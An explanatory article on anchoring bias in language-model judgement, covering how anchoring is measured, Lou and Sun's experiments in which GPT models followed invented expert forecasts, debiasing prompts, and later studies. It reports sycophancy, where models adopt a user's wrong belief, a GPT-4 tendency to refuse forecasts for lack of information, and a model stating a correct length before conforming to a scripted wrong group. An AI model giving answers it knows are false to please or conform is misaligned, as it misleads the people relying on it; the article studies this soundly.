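# Anchoring bias in large language model judgement: expert opinions, step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore

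## Anchoring and how it is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to move towards a number or an opinion that came just before it. Psychologists first studied it in people, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show it too. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, to forecast the temperature in Ottawa at 1 PM on a Sunday. They gave it one fact, that the temperature at the same hour a week earlier was 68°F, and GPT-4 forecast 68°F in all 30 runs. They then added a single line with one person's guess and no reason for it. In a version of the test that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the forecasts averaged 60.90°F after "Tom" guessed 60°F and 75.73°F after "Sally" guessed 76°F.

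*Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) had already used this question to measure anchoring in players of a prediction game called Play the Future. Tom and Sally appear in the prompt as forecasters from that game.

An anchor here is any number, label or opinion that appears before a judgement and may shift that judgement towards it. An irrelevant anchor, such as a random number, carries no information about the answer. An informative anchor is one a reasonable judge could treat as evidence. An expert anchor comes from a person or body that the prompt presents as knowledgeable. Lou and Sun count Tom's guess as an expert opinion, although the line gives only his first name and the initials of the game.

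### Anchoring in people

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Each participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

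Hundreds of experiments followed, on subjects from house prices to criminal sentences. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 measured effects and found a large overall effect (Hedges' g = 0.825), meaning that the average answers of the compared groups were about 0.8 standard deviations apart. The effect stayed large after correcting for the tendency to publish only successful experiments. But it was weaker, and in some cases absent, when the anchor was a random number. The wheel experiment is therefore a poor guide to the typical case, where the anchor seems related to the question.

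Psychologists have proposed three main explanations. The oldest, from Tversky and Kahneman, is insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. To support this, they gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in rising order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in the review chapter *Anchoring effect*, object that this can only explain the effect of anchors a person finds unacceptable. Someone who thinks 65% is a possible answer has no reason to adjust away from it, yet plausible anchors also influence estimates. More recently, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying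 the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, looked for the one-directional movement away from the anchor that the theory predicts and found no evidence of it.

A simpler explanation, numeric priming, is that a number someone has just seen is easy to recall and so influences their next estimate, whatever the number referred to. In one experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, people who had copied out five pages of numbers around 4,500 gave higher estimates of how many students at their university would get cancer than people who had copied out words. But numeric priming has trouble explaining why a number presented as an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affects estimates of its height more than estimates of its width. It also has trouble explaining how anchoring can last a week, during which a person sees many other numbers.

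Mussweiler and colleagues prefer selective recall, which they call selective accessibility. To decide whether the answer is above or below the anchor, a person briefly considers whether the anchor might be right, and so recalls facts that fit it. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when the person makes an estimate. The direct evidence comes from a study in which participants compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, and then had to recognise words on a screen as quickly as they could. They recognised "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster after the high anchor, and the names of cheap cars faster after the low one.

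A fourth account is less common but fits Tom and Sally better than the others. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker mentions a number for a reason, so they take it as a hint about the answer. Mussweiler and colleagues accept that such inferences may explain anchors with a clear bearing on the question, such as the asking price of a house, but the inferences cannot explain the effect of a number spun on a wheel of fortune.

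All of these are theories about human memory and conversation, and a language model might produce the same shift in some other way. The measures below describe the size of the shift, whatever its cause.

### The anchoring index and the baseline shift

In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out a way to compare anchoring across questions with very different units. A first group, the calibration group, estimates each quantity without any anchor. The experimenters then take the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for new participants. One of their questions, which *What have I just done?* recounts, asked whether the Mississippi River is longer or shorter than 70 miles, or than 2,000 miles, before asking for its length. Their anchoring index divides the distance between the answers by the distance between the anchors:

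anchoring index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

In an invented example, one group considers whether a tower is taller or shorter than 50 metres, and another considers whether it is taller or shorter than 250 metres. The first group's median estimate of the height is 110 metres and the second's is 190. The index is (190 − 110) ÷ (250 − 50) = 0.4. A value of 0 means that the two median estimates were the same, and 1 means that they were as far apart as the anchors.

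The index can also fall below 0, if answers move away from the anchors, or rise above 1. For the Ottawa question under the plain prompt, without the request for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's average forecasts after the two guesses differed by 12.69 degrees. The guesses were 16 degrees apart, which gives 0.79. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, reached 15.33 degrees, or 0.96. (These figures use averages in place of medians.)

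When a quantity ranges over several orders of magnitude, a few huge answers can outweigh the rest, so *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses logarithms of both the answers and the anchors. If anchors of 100 and 1,000 produce answers of 200 and 400, the ordinary index is 200 ÷ 900, or 0.22. The logarithmic index is ln 2 ÷ ln 10, or 0.30, because the answers differ by a factor of two and the anchors by a factor of ten. The paper also calculates the index separately for irrelevant and informative anchors, then subtracts the irrelevant-anchor index from the informative-anchor index. The difference should be clearly positive for a judge who considers where a number comes from.

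The other common measure is the shift from a no-anchor baseline. The researcher puts the same question to the same model with the anchor removed, and subtracts that answer from the anchored one. It sounds like a minor variation on the index, but the two can give opposite verdicts. Suppose that a marker gives an essay 70 out of 100 when no earlier mark is visible:

| Earlier marks shown | New marks given | Anchoring index | Shift from 70 | Average shift |
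|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or 60 | 60 or 60 | 0 | −10 or −10 | −10 |
| 60 or 80 | 65 or 75 | 0.5 | −5 or +5 | 0 |
| 40 or 60 | 58 or 66 | 0.4 | −12 or −4 | −8 |

In the first row, any low mark lowers the essay's score by ten points, however low the mark is. The index compares only the two anchored groups with each other, so it does not capture this drop at all. In the second row, the anchoring effect is strong, but averaging the two shifts cancels them out.

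The first row has a counterpart in practice. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied LLM judges, which are language models that score, label or accept the work of people or other models. In one test, GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, sometimes after seeing an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. With several anchors, the natural equivalent of the index is a slope, which measures how much the new score rises for each extra point in the earlier one. A warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the slope from 0.267 to −0.007, but the earlier score still lowered the average, which the slope does not measure. The average was 4.500 without the earlier evaluation and 4.043 with both the evaluation and the warning, a shift of −0.457, slightly larger than the −0.429 without the warning.

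The baseline shift also has a weakness, because it reflects every change to the prompt, not only the anchor. Kapetanovic and colleagues added a short block that, alongside the anchor, described the work as a revision and gave the number of the attempt. A judge might mark work down just for being a revision. They say that separating these causes would take a matching block with an irrelevant number. A careful study reports both measures and keeps the two prompts identical apart from the anchor.

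### What a language model's answer consists of

The prompt is the text that a user or program sends to a language model. The context is everything the model can draw on at a given moment: the prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation, and whatever the model has written so far. An anchor is part of the context, and an instruction to ignore it adds text but does not remove the anchor.

The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score z is usually proportional to exp(z ÷ T), where T is the sampling temperature, a setting the user can often choose. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. The probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and about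 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token. In the later discussion, confidence means how strongly these probabilities favour one answer.

Token probabilities can show an anchor's effect in more detail than the answers do. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the first digit of GPT-4.1's score for a piece of creative writing. Without the earlier evaluation, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With it, "4" had practically all the probability, whichever earlier score the prompt contained. The average score fell from 5.00 to 4.358, and about a third of the fall already appeared when the prompt only called the text a revision. They chose this text because the effect on it was strong, so the result doesn't show how common the pattern is. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measures anchoring directly as a change in the probabilities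 of candidate answers, which can detect an effect too weak to change the model's final answer. Most of the effects he found in six open-source models were towards the anchor, though their size varied considerably.

At temperatures above 0, the same prompt can produce different answers, so researchers run it repeatedly and average the results. Lou and Sun ran each question 30 times at a temperature of 0.8, but the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o barely varied in 78 of the 108 sets of runs without an added guess. Thirty identical answers are little more evidence about anchoring in general than one answer, and a tiny p-value from such runs applies only to that question. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 192,000 calls on only 20 texts, so they based their margins of error on the variation between texts.

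A chain-of-thought prompt is an instruction to reason step by step before answering. Kapetanovic and colleagues told the judge to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, and to base the score only on that analysis. A reasoning model needs no such instruction because its developers have trained it to reason at length before answering. In both cases the reasoning becomes part of the context, including any mention of the anchor. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models using a signed score, which is positive when a model errs in the same direction as people and negative when it errs in the opposite direction.

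### Anchoring, sycophancy and copying

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) lists numerical estimation, negotiation and decision-making among the tasks in which earlier studies found anchoring-like effects. However, some apparent anchoring may have one of two other explanations.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also counts flattery and the endorsement of a user's preferences. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) define it more narrowly as conforming to a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong, which is the sense that overlaps with anchoring. They gave seven small models multiple-choice questions together with a user's belief in a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. Some of these matches are coincidence, because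 a model that would have erred anyway will sometimes pick the same wrong answer as the user, so this measurement also needs a baseline.

When Wang and colleagues changed "I believe" to "they believe", attributing the opinion to a third party instead of the user, agreement fell in all seven models, by an average of 13.6%. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact figure may not carry over. The comparison is still a useful test, because a shift that depends on the opinion being the user's own is more likely due to sycophancy. Tom is not the user, so agreeing with his guess doesn't flatter the user unless the model interprets passing it on as endorsement.

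Copying means that the model repeats a number from the prompt without weighing it against anything. GPT-4 appears to have copied on two of Lou and Sun's questions. The guesses were 150,000 apart on one and 800,505 apart on the other, and GPT-4's average answers differed by exactly those amounts. Averages can also hide copying. If 15 of 30 runs return Tom's 60 and the other 15 return 68, the mean is 64, the same as if every run had returned 64. The index is also the same, so the two cases can be distinguished only by looking at the individual answers.

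Lou and Sun checked for blind copying with eight questions in which the background fact had no bearing on the answer. One asked how many upvotes a Reddit post would receive and gave the forum's number of subscribers. The answers varied widely from run to run, which suggests that the models were not repeating the number they were given. This is weaker evidence that the models did not copy Tom's guess, because his guess is already in degrees and could itself serve as a forecast.

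One third-party opinion can therefore lead to anchoring, sycophancy or copying. A forecast of 64 after Tom's 60 looks like anchoring. A shift that grows when the user says "I think it will be 60" is partly sycophancy. A forecast of exactly 60 may be a copy, but a forecaster who trusted Tom completely would also give 60. A researcher can distinguish copying from trust by attaching the same 60 to something unrelated, such as the price of a festival ticket, and checking whether the model still gives 60 as the temperature.

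## What expert predictions did to GPT-4's forecasts

The Ottawa question is one of 62 that Lou and Sun put to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in an experiment published in December 2024. An earlier, smaller study, Nguyen's *Human bias in AI models?* (2024), used five questions about finance and tried two prompts against anchoring. One asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, and the other read "Ignore our previous conversation but remember your role". According to Lou and Sun, neither prompt reduced the effect consistently across models. Lou and Sun wanted to ask more questions on a wider range of subjects and to measure how far the answers moved.

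### Questions from a prediction game

All 62 questions come from the human study by Yasseri and Reher, who put them in the game Play the Future in May and June 2018. The 549 players who answered did not know they were in an experiment. The questions range from Tesla's share price to how often the letter "a" would appear in a tweet from Ascot racecourse. Every player saw a first hint, usually a recent value of the quantity in question. Players could open a second hint with a key, which the game replaced for free every four hours. The second hint came in two versions, usually one high and one low, and players who opened it received one at random.

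On 42 of the questions, both versions of the second hint were facts. For Tesla, the first hint was the price at 1 PM the previous Tuesday, $334.34, and the second was either that day's low of $326.00 or its high of $343.55. Another eight questions, including the one about upvotes on Reddit, had an irrelevant first hint. Both versions of their second hint were still useful, such as the highest and lowest number of upvotes among the last ten posts, so these eight do not test irrelevant anchors in the usual sense.

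On the remaining 12 questions the second hint was a prediction, like Tom's 60°F or Sally's 76°F. Yasseri and Reher made these predictions up and attributed them to members of the game's team. (One of the 24 hints is really a fact. For the number of people who would present at an Apple event, one version was a prediction of 8 and the other was the previous year's figure, 12.)

On eight of the 12 questions, the two versions of the expert prediction lie equally far above and below the first hint. For example, 60 and 76 degrees are each eight degrees from a first hint of 68. On the other four questions, both versions lie above the hint, one twice as far as the other. For a music video with 234,700 views, the predictions were 384,700 and 534,700. The "expert" predictions were therefore just the first hint moved up or down by one or two fixed steps, though neither the players nor the models could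 know this.

Lou and Sun gave each model every question in three conditions: with the first hint only, with the first hint and one version of the second, and with the first hint and the other version. They ran each combination 30 times, which gave 5,580 answers per model. In the prompt they told the model that the hints "may or may not be relevant" and asked for "an educated guess based on the provided information". They asked for a guess because GPT-4 sometimes refused to make a prediction for lack of information. Tom's number was part of the provided information, so a model that used it was also following the prompt.

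### How far the forecasts moved

Lou and Sun analysed the eight questions with irrelevant first hints separately. The other 54 questions, each put to three models, give 162 comparisons. For each one, they checked whether the average answer was higher after the higher version of the second hint. They report 11 exceptions, nine of them from GPT-3.5, but a strict count of the signs of the differences in their published table gives 14. Both counts are far below the 81 or so exceptions expected if the answers were unrelated to the hints.

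All of the exceptions are on questions with factual hints. By the published count, six of the 11 come from seven questions that ask for a length of time, such as the duration of a flight or a music video. Lou and Sun suspect that the models were slightly worse at predicting times than other numbers. For the eight questions with an irrelevant first hint, the differences followed no consistent direction, which Lou and Sun attribute to the large random variation in the answers.

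The pattern held for all three models on all 12 expert questions. If the direction on each question were a coin toss, a single model would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of fitting the pattern on all 12.

The size of the shift is easier to interpret here than in most anchoring experiments because of how the predictions were spaced. Suppose that a model repeats the first hint when it sees nothing else, as GPT-4 did for Ottawa, and that a prediction moves its answer a fraction *w* of the way towards the predicted value. The model then answers 68 − 8*w* after Tom's guess and 68 + 8*w* after Sally's. These answers are 16*w* apart, and dividing by the 16 degrees between the guesses gives an anchoring index of *w*. The same calculation works for the other 11 questions. The index is therefore the weight of the prediction, and the weight of the first hint is 1 − *w*.

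On this reading, GPT-4, with an index of 0.79 for Ottawa, gave one person's unexplained guess nearly four times as much weight as the temperature measured a week earlier. GPT-4o, with an index of 0.96, gave the measurement almost no weight.

The two questions on which GPT-4 appears to have copied the predictions, with an index of exactly 1, both asked about YouTube views. One was about the video with 234,700 views, and the other was about a video with 4,206,205, for which the predictions were 5,006,710 and 5,807,215. A video's total views normally only rise, so last week's total could serve as a lower limit but hardly as a forecast, which left GPT-4 with little to go on except the prediction.

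Dividing each published difference by the gap between the hints, and averaging over the 12 expert questions, gives an index of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Factual hints had much less influence. Lou and Sun report an average index of about 0.45 for GPT-4 without specifying which questions it covers. If it covers only the 42 factual questions, 0.45 is the figure for factual hints. If it includes the expert questions too, the rest must average only about a third to bring the overall figure down to 0.45. (This is approximate, since the published formula uses medians and the 0.88 uses averages.)

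In the factual question about Tesla, the two hints are $17.55 apart, so with an index in this range the average forecasts would differ by roughly $6 to $8. In another factual question, about a flight from Toronto to Paris, the hints were the shortest and longest durations in a ten-day period, 6 hours 23 minutes and 6 hours 51 minutes, so the forecasts would differ by about 9 to 13 minutes. At the expert average index of 0.88, the differences would be about $15 and 25 minutes.

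In one example of the milder effect, GPT-4 had to predict the price of the last device announced at an Apple event. It first received the price of an iPhone ($699) as a hint, then that of an Apple Watch ($399). It answered $499, which is closer to the second hint but doesn't match either.

For people, Yasseri and Reher found a mean index of 0.61 over all questions. Lou and Sun compare this with GPT-4's 0.45 and conclude that people seem easier to influence. The comparison is weak because GPT-4's average comes mostly from questions with factual hints, and its index on the expert questions was well above 0.61. There is no separate human index for the expert questions, but the players also reacted more strongly to predictions than to facts. After seeing a prediction, their median forecasts moved further relative to the normal spread of answers, and players who saw the same prediction agreed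 more closely.

The players also had a day or two to answer and could look up a weather forecast, which GPT-4 could not do in this experiment. But they had spent a key on the second hint, and Yasseri and Reher suggest that this may have made them value it more.

Lou and Sun found that a larger gap between the hints often led to a larger gap between the answers, as in the human study. This is weaker evidence of another parallel with people than it seems, because they compared the gaps in their original units. A question about hundreds of thousands of views will produce larger differences than one about degrees, however strong the anchoring. Yasseri and Reher had avoided this problem by dividing both gaps by the standard deviation of the answers from players who saw only the first hint. This correction often fails for GPT-4 and GPT-4o because all 30 answers were the same, so the standard deviation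 is zero.

### Four prompts meant to resist the prediction

Lou and Sun then tried to reduce the effect on the expert questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Apart from showing GPT-4 both predictions at once, which changes the evidence as well as the instructions, they tested four prompts:

- **Chain of thought** asks for step-by-step reasoning.
- **Principles first** asks the model to set out the principles behind its answer before giving the answer.
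- **Ignore** tells it to disregard the prediction.
- **Reflection** asks it to go back over its reasoning and correct it.

They concluded that none of the four was effective enough. Their main evidence was that the answers after the two predictions still differed, with very small p-values. A small p-value can show that some of the shift remains, but not that it is as large as before. Suppose a prompt reduced a 16-degree gap between the Ottawa forecasts to one degree, and the 30 answers in each group varied by only a tenth of a degree. The p-value would still be tiny, even though the prompt had removed over 90% of the effect.

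The sizes of the shifts are more informative. These are the average indices over the 12 expert questions, calculated from the differences that Lou and Sun published:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No added strategy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Chain of thought | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The results in the table support the paper's conclusion. The largest reduction was 0.01, for GPT-4 with reflection. GPT-4o's average was higher with every prompt than without one.

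The results are not strong enough to conclude that reasoning made GPT-4o more susceptible to anchoring. The largest increase in the table is 0.11, and with only 12 questions, a single question going from no anchoring to full adoption of the anchor would raise the average by 0.08. The index did change considerably on individual questions. For Ottawa, the chain-of-thought prompt increased GPT-4's index from 0.79 to 0.93.

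The ignore instruction also narrowed some gaps. Question 12 asked how many likes an Instagram post by the auction house Sotheby's would get. The average for recent posts was 3,078, and the expert predictions were 2,228 and 3,928. The instruction cut the gap between the answers by about half. But the average index over all 12 questions did not fall for either model, so the improvement on this question must have come with larger gaps on others.

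Tăbușcă (2025), in a favourable review of the study for Qeios, a site that publishes preprints together with reviews, asks for more explanation of why the prompts failed. The wording of the ignore prompt, which Lou and Sun print in an appendix, may be part of the reason. It describes the hints as containing "an answer from a PTF expert" (PTF stands for Play the Future) and then asks the model to ignore that answer. The ordinary prompt doesn't call Tom an expert, so a model could reasonably find his guess more credible after reading the instruction to ignore it.

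The same prompt still asks for a guess "based on the provided information" and lists the prediction among the hints. It also asks the model to explain its principles first, and it ends with a pre-written opening for the model's reply, which promises an answer "step by step". The "Ignore" row in the table therefore tests several instructions together. Its closest comparison is the principles-first row, which shares one of those instructions, rather than the row without any strategy. The ignore prompt's index is 0.03 higher than the principles-first index for GPT-4o and 0.03 lower for GPT-4, which is practically no difference. A plainer instruction, such as "do not use the second hint", might have done better or worse, but these results don't show which.

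### How far the results extend

All three models came from one company, which is the study's most obvious limit. Aksoy (2025), in a more critical review of the preprint, argues that its claims should be about GPT models, not language models in general. O'Sullivan (2025), in a short review, also asks for more models and for questions from more than one source.

A later experiment largely meets the first request. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from seven developers on 100 new questions. In 60 of them, the model first had to decide whether a quantity was higher or lower than an anchor, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. In the other 40, an unrelated number came before the question, such as the number a slot machine had stopped on. They counted a question as anchored only if the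 effect was both statistically significant and above a minimum size (an index of 0.4 for the first group). The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for a large reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, to 60.5% for a very small model from the same family, and was 27.3% for GPT-4o.

Anchoring is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models. But none of these anchors came from an expert, so the experiment doesn't show whether other companies' models would have followed Tom's and Sally's predictions as closely. GPT-4o's average index was 0.34 on the higher-or-lower questions, less than half of its 0.78 on the expert questions. The questions and procedure differed, so this is only a rough indication that someone's prediction has a stronger effect than a bare number.

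Lou and Sun found that the stronger models were "more consistently" biased, while Huang and colleagues found that larger models were generally anchored less, and reasoning models least of all. Much of this apparent conflict disappears once the consistency of the bias is separated from its size. GPT-3.5's answers varied more from run to run, so its average difference could more easily have the wrong sign. A stronger model with steady answers will show the right sign even when the shift is small. Aksoy similarly argues that less variation makes a model more consistent, which is not the same as more biased.

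Aksoy's statistical objections carry less weight for the expert questions than for the rest. Aksoy objects that Lou and Sun ran many significance tests without correcting for the number. With 162 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about eight would come out significant even if the hints had no effect, which is a good reason to distrust any single small effect among the factual questions. But the missing correction cannot explain why the answers moved the expected way in all 36 comparisons with expert predictions. Aksoy also objects that a sampling temperature of 0.8 adds noise. It probably did for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o usually gave the same answer all 30 times.

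A more serious problem is that Lou and Sun's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. They conclude that models are much easier to bias with expert anchors, since the predictions had a stronger effect than the facts. But the predictions and the facts appeared on different questions, and they differed in more than their source. "60°F" already answers a question about Sunday's temperature, while a model has to decide how to use last Tuesday's highest share price to forecast next Tuesday's price. The predictions may have had a stronger effect because Tom seemed to be an authority, or simply because they supplied a ready-made answer.

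To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change only the source of the number, attributing 60°F to a meteorologist in one prompt, to a stranger in another and to no one in a third. Yasseri and Reher had called for this kind of comparison in people after finding that their players reacted more strongly to the predictions. Lou and Sun reused the questions unchanged, so their results show that GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed a stated prediction closely, but not how much of that was due to the person who made it.

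## When following an expert is a bias

Moving towards someone else's forecast is often sensible, because an expert's opinion is evidence. A person who guesses tomorrow's temperature in a foreign city and then hears a local meteorologist's prediction should change their guess, and so should a language model. The shift is a bias only if it is larger or smaller than the evidence justifies. GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved most of the way to forecasts from people they knew almost nothing about. That looks like a mistake, but the anchoring index alone doesn't show whether they moved too far.

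### How much weight an opinion deserves

In the simplest case there is an exact answer. Suppose a model has its own estimate of a quantity and an expert has another. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and knowing one error would not help anyone predict the other. The model answers with a weighted average, in which the expert's estimate has a weight of *w* and its own has a weight of 1 − *w*. The error variance of an estimate is its average squared error, and for the combined answer this is

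(1 − w)² × model's error variance + w² × expert's error variance

The error variance is smallest when

w = model's error variance ÷ (model's error variance + expert's error variance)

Bayes's rule, the probability rule for revising a belief given evidence, gives the same weight if both errors follow a bell curve. When the model and the expert are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5. If the expert's typical error (the square root of the variance) is half the model's, the expert's variance is a quarter of the model's, and the weight is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8.

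For the Ottawa question that Lou and Sun used, the anchoring index is the weight that the model gave to the guess, so the formula can also be used to find how accurate the guesser must be for that weight to be right. GPT-4o's index of 0.96 is right if the guesser's error variance is 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or one twenty-fourth, of the model's own. The guesser's typical error would then be about a fifth of the model's. GPT-4's index of 0.79 is right if the guesser's typical error is about half the model's.

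Tom and Sally can't have been that accurate. Their guesses of 60°F and 76°F are 16 degrees apart, so their typical error was at least 8 degrees. For GPT-4o's weight to be right, the forecast it made without seeing a guess would have had to miss by about 39 degrees, and temperatures at the same hour a week apart rarely differ by that much. GPT-4's weight requires a miss of about 15 degrees, which is large but not absurd.

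This does not quite prove that GPT-4o was unreasonable. It was given only one guess at a time, so it had no evidence that the forecasters disagreed. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a real forecaster would know last week's temperature too. If an expert has already used all the information available to the model, the model has nothing to add and should adopt the expert's forecast. Even a moderate overlap greatly increases the weight the expert should get. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, a weight of 0.96 is right for an expert whose typical error is a little over half the model's.

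The right weight for these guesses was 0, because Yasseri and Reher had made them up from last week's temperature alone. But that information was not available to GPT-4o. Whether a model is biased depends on the information available to it, and most experiments on expert opinions are vague about what that information was.

A model that knows anything about a question should give no weight to a number that the prompt describes as random, so moving towards that number is clearly a mistake. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) recounts experiments in which experienced legal professionals made the same mistake, adjusting criminal sentences towards random numbers. In one experiment, the participants had produced the number themselves by tossing two dice.

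A loss of accuracy when the expert is wrong is weaker evidence of bias, because anyone who trusts a usually reliable source will sometimes repeat its mistakes. An evaluation has to compare this loss with the gain when the expert is right. Another sign of bias is that the weight a model gives an expert's opinion has little to do with the expert's reliability. A model should follow a specialist more closely than a trainee, and both less closely on questions it can answer by itself.

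### Random numbers, reference works and advisers

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, the most direct test on recent models, An-Sheng Jhang gave models the same number but attributed it to two different sources. Jhang used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from the set that Huang and colleagues had built. For each question, Jhang multiplied the true answer by 1.5 for a high anchor and divided it by 1.5 for a low one, so a true answer of 300 gave anchors of 450 and 200. Jhang described the number as coming from an unrelated random-number generator in one version of the prompt and from a "reliable reference source" in the other.

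A separate experiment tested advice. In 32 short stories, a person had to choose between two options, such as two software settings or two subscriptions, and the model gave the probability that one of them was better for that person. In some versions an independent adviser, who had reviewed the person's circumstances, recommended that option, and in others the adviser recommended the alternative. The effect of the advice is the difference between the two probabilities, in percentage points. These are the averages when the models gave a single answer:

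| Model | Index, random number | Index, reference source | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | 0.04 | 0.22 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | 0.03 | 0.01 | 71.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | 64.9 |

The random numbers had almost no effect on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 95% confidence intervals run from −0.15 to 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from −0.07 to 0.10 for Sonnet 5.5, so a large effect is unlikely in either. But both models moved more than 40% of the way towards the same numbers when the numbers came from a reference source. On this evidence, how far these models move towards a number depends on where it came from.

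The estimates in the last two rows are much less certain. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, appears to follow random numbers and move away from reference works, but its interval for random numbers runs from −0.20 to 2.24. The interval for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, is almost as wide.

A model that ignores random numbers may still give the reference source the wrong weight. That source was always wrong by a factor of 1.5, and Jhang notes that a model that already has the exact answer may reasonably ignore it. In a preliminary set of questions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the true answer in 80% of its estimates without an anchor. If the main questions were about as easy, it must have moved toward the anchor on some that it could have answered correctly, because adopting the anchor fully on the other 20% and ignoring it elsewhere would give an average index of only 0.2.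 The same reasoning applies to Sonnet 5.5, which gave the true answer in 70% of its preliminary estimates.

Partial trust in a reference work is still defensible, since a model's memory can be wrong too. But Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting also got 80% of the preliminary answers right, and its index was 0.01. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini seem to have had similar knowledge and were given the same source, so probably at most one of them weighted it correctly. The experiment does not show which was closer.

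The advice had large effects in every model. Jhang included it mainly to check that the questions could detect an effect, and compared it with two labels that should have had none. One label described an option as the status quo, and the other described it as already filled in on a form. In both cases, the prompt said that the option had been chosen at random. These labels moved GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 by less than 1.5 points.

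An effect of 50 points corresponds to fairly modest trust in the adviser. Suppose a model starts at 50% and treats the adviser as right three times in four. Bayes's rule takes it to 75% when the adviser recommends the option and to 25% when the adviser recommends the alternative, a difference of 50 points. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 had effects close to this. Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting behaved roughly as if the adviser were right 86% of the time. The stories have no correct answers, so nobody can say whether 75% or 86% is too much trust to place in an adviser who has studied the case, but it would be stranger if the advice had made no difference.

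### Facts a model knows and facts nobody knows

The right weight to give an expert's opinion also depends on how much the model knows. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B at both extremes, asking it about familiar general-knowledge quantities and about invented commodities, for which no answer exists outside the experiment.

Bose tested six versions of the prompt. They described the task as either a study of anchoring bias or a routine estimation exercise, and gave the model no personality, an agreeable one or a sceptical one. On the familiar quantities, the median anchoring index was exactly 0 in all six versions. On the invented ones it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model's estimates were typically very close to the anchor. Telling the model that the study was about anchoring did not reduce the effect and, if anything, slightly increased it.

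Both results fit the formula. If the model reliably answers correctly without the source, its error variance is 0, so the source should get a weight of 0. If it has no information about the answer, its error variance is very large, and even a poor source should get a weight close to 1. Bose first described the result as mechanical, but later gave equal standing to the view that using the only available signal is rational. A randomly generated number would still be uninformative, but a model with no better estimate would lose little by repeating it.

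In 3% to 4% of the questions about invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

Bose's experiment did not include questions on which the model has a rough idea of the answer. People typically have an index of about 0.49, and they anchor even on subjects they partly know. If a model weighed evidence properly, its index would rise gradually as its knowledge got worse. Another model might copy the anchor whenever it has no stored answer. Both would score close to 0 on familiar facts and close to 1 on invented ones, so distinguishing them would take the questions Bose had not yet run. These anchoring results also come from a single model.

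Bose also tested a case where following others is plainly wrong. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment, several people working with the experimenter all claimed that two obviously different lines were the same length, and about a third of real participants went along with them. In Bose's version, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model's turn. gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt called this a group task, but it followed them 83.3% of the time when the prompt called it a replication of the Asch experiment. In some of these answers, it stated the correct length and then went along with the group.

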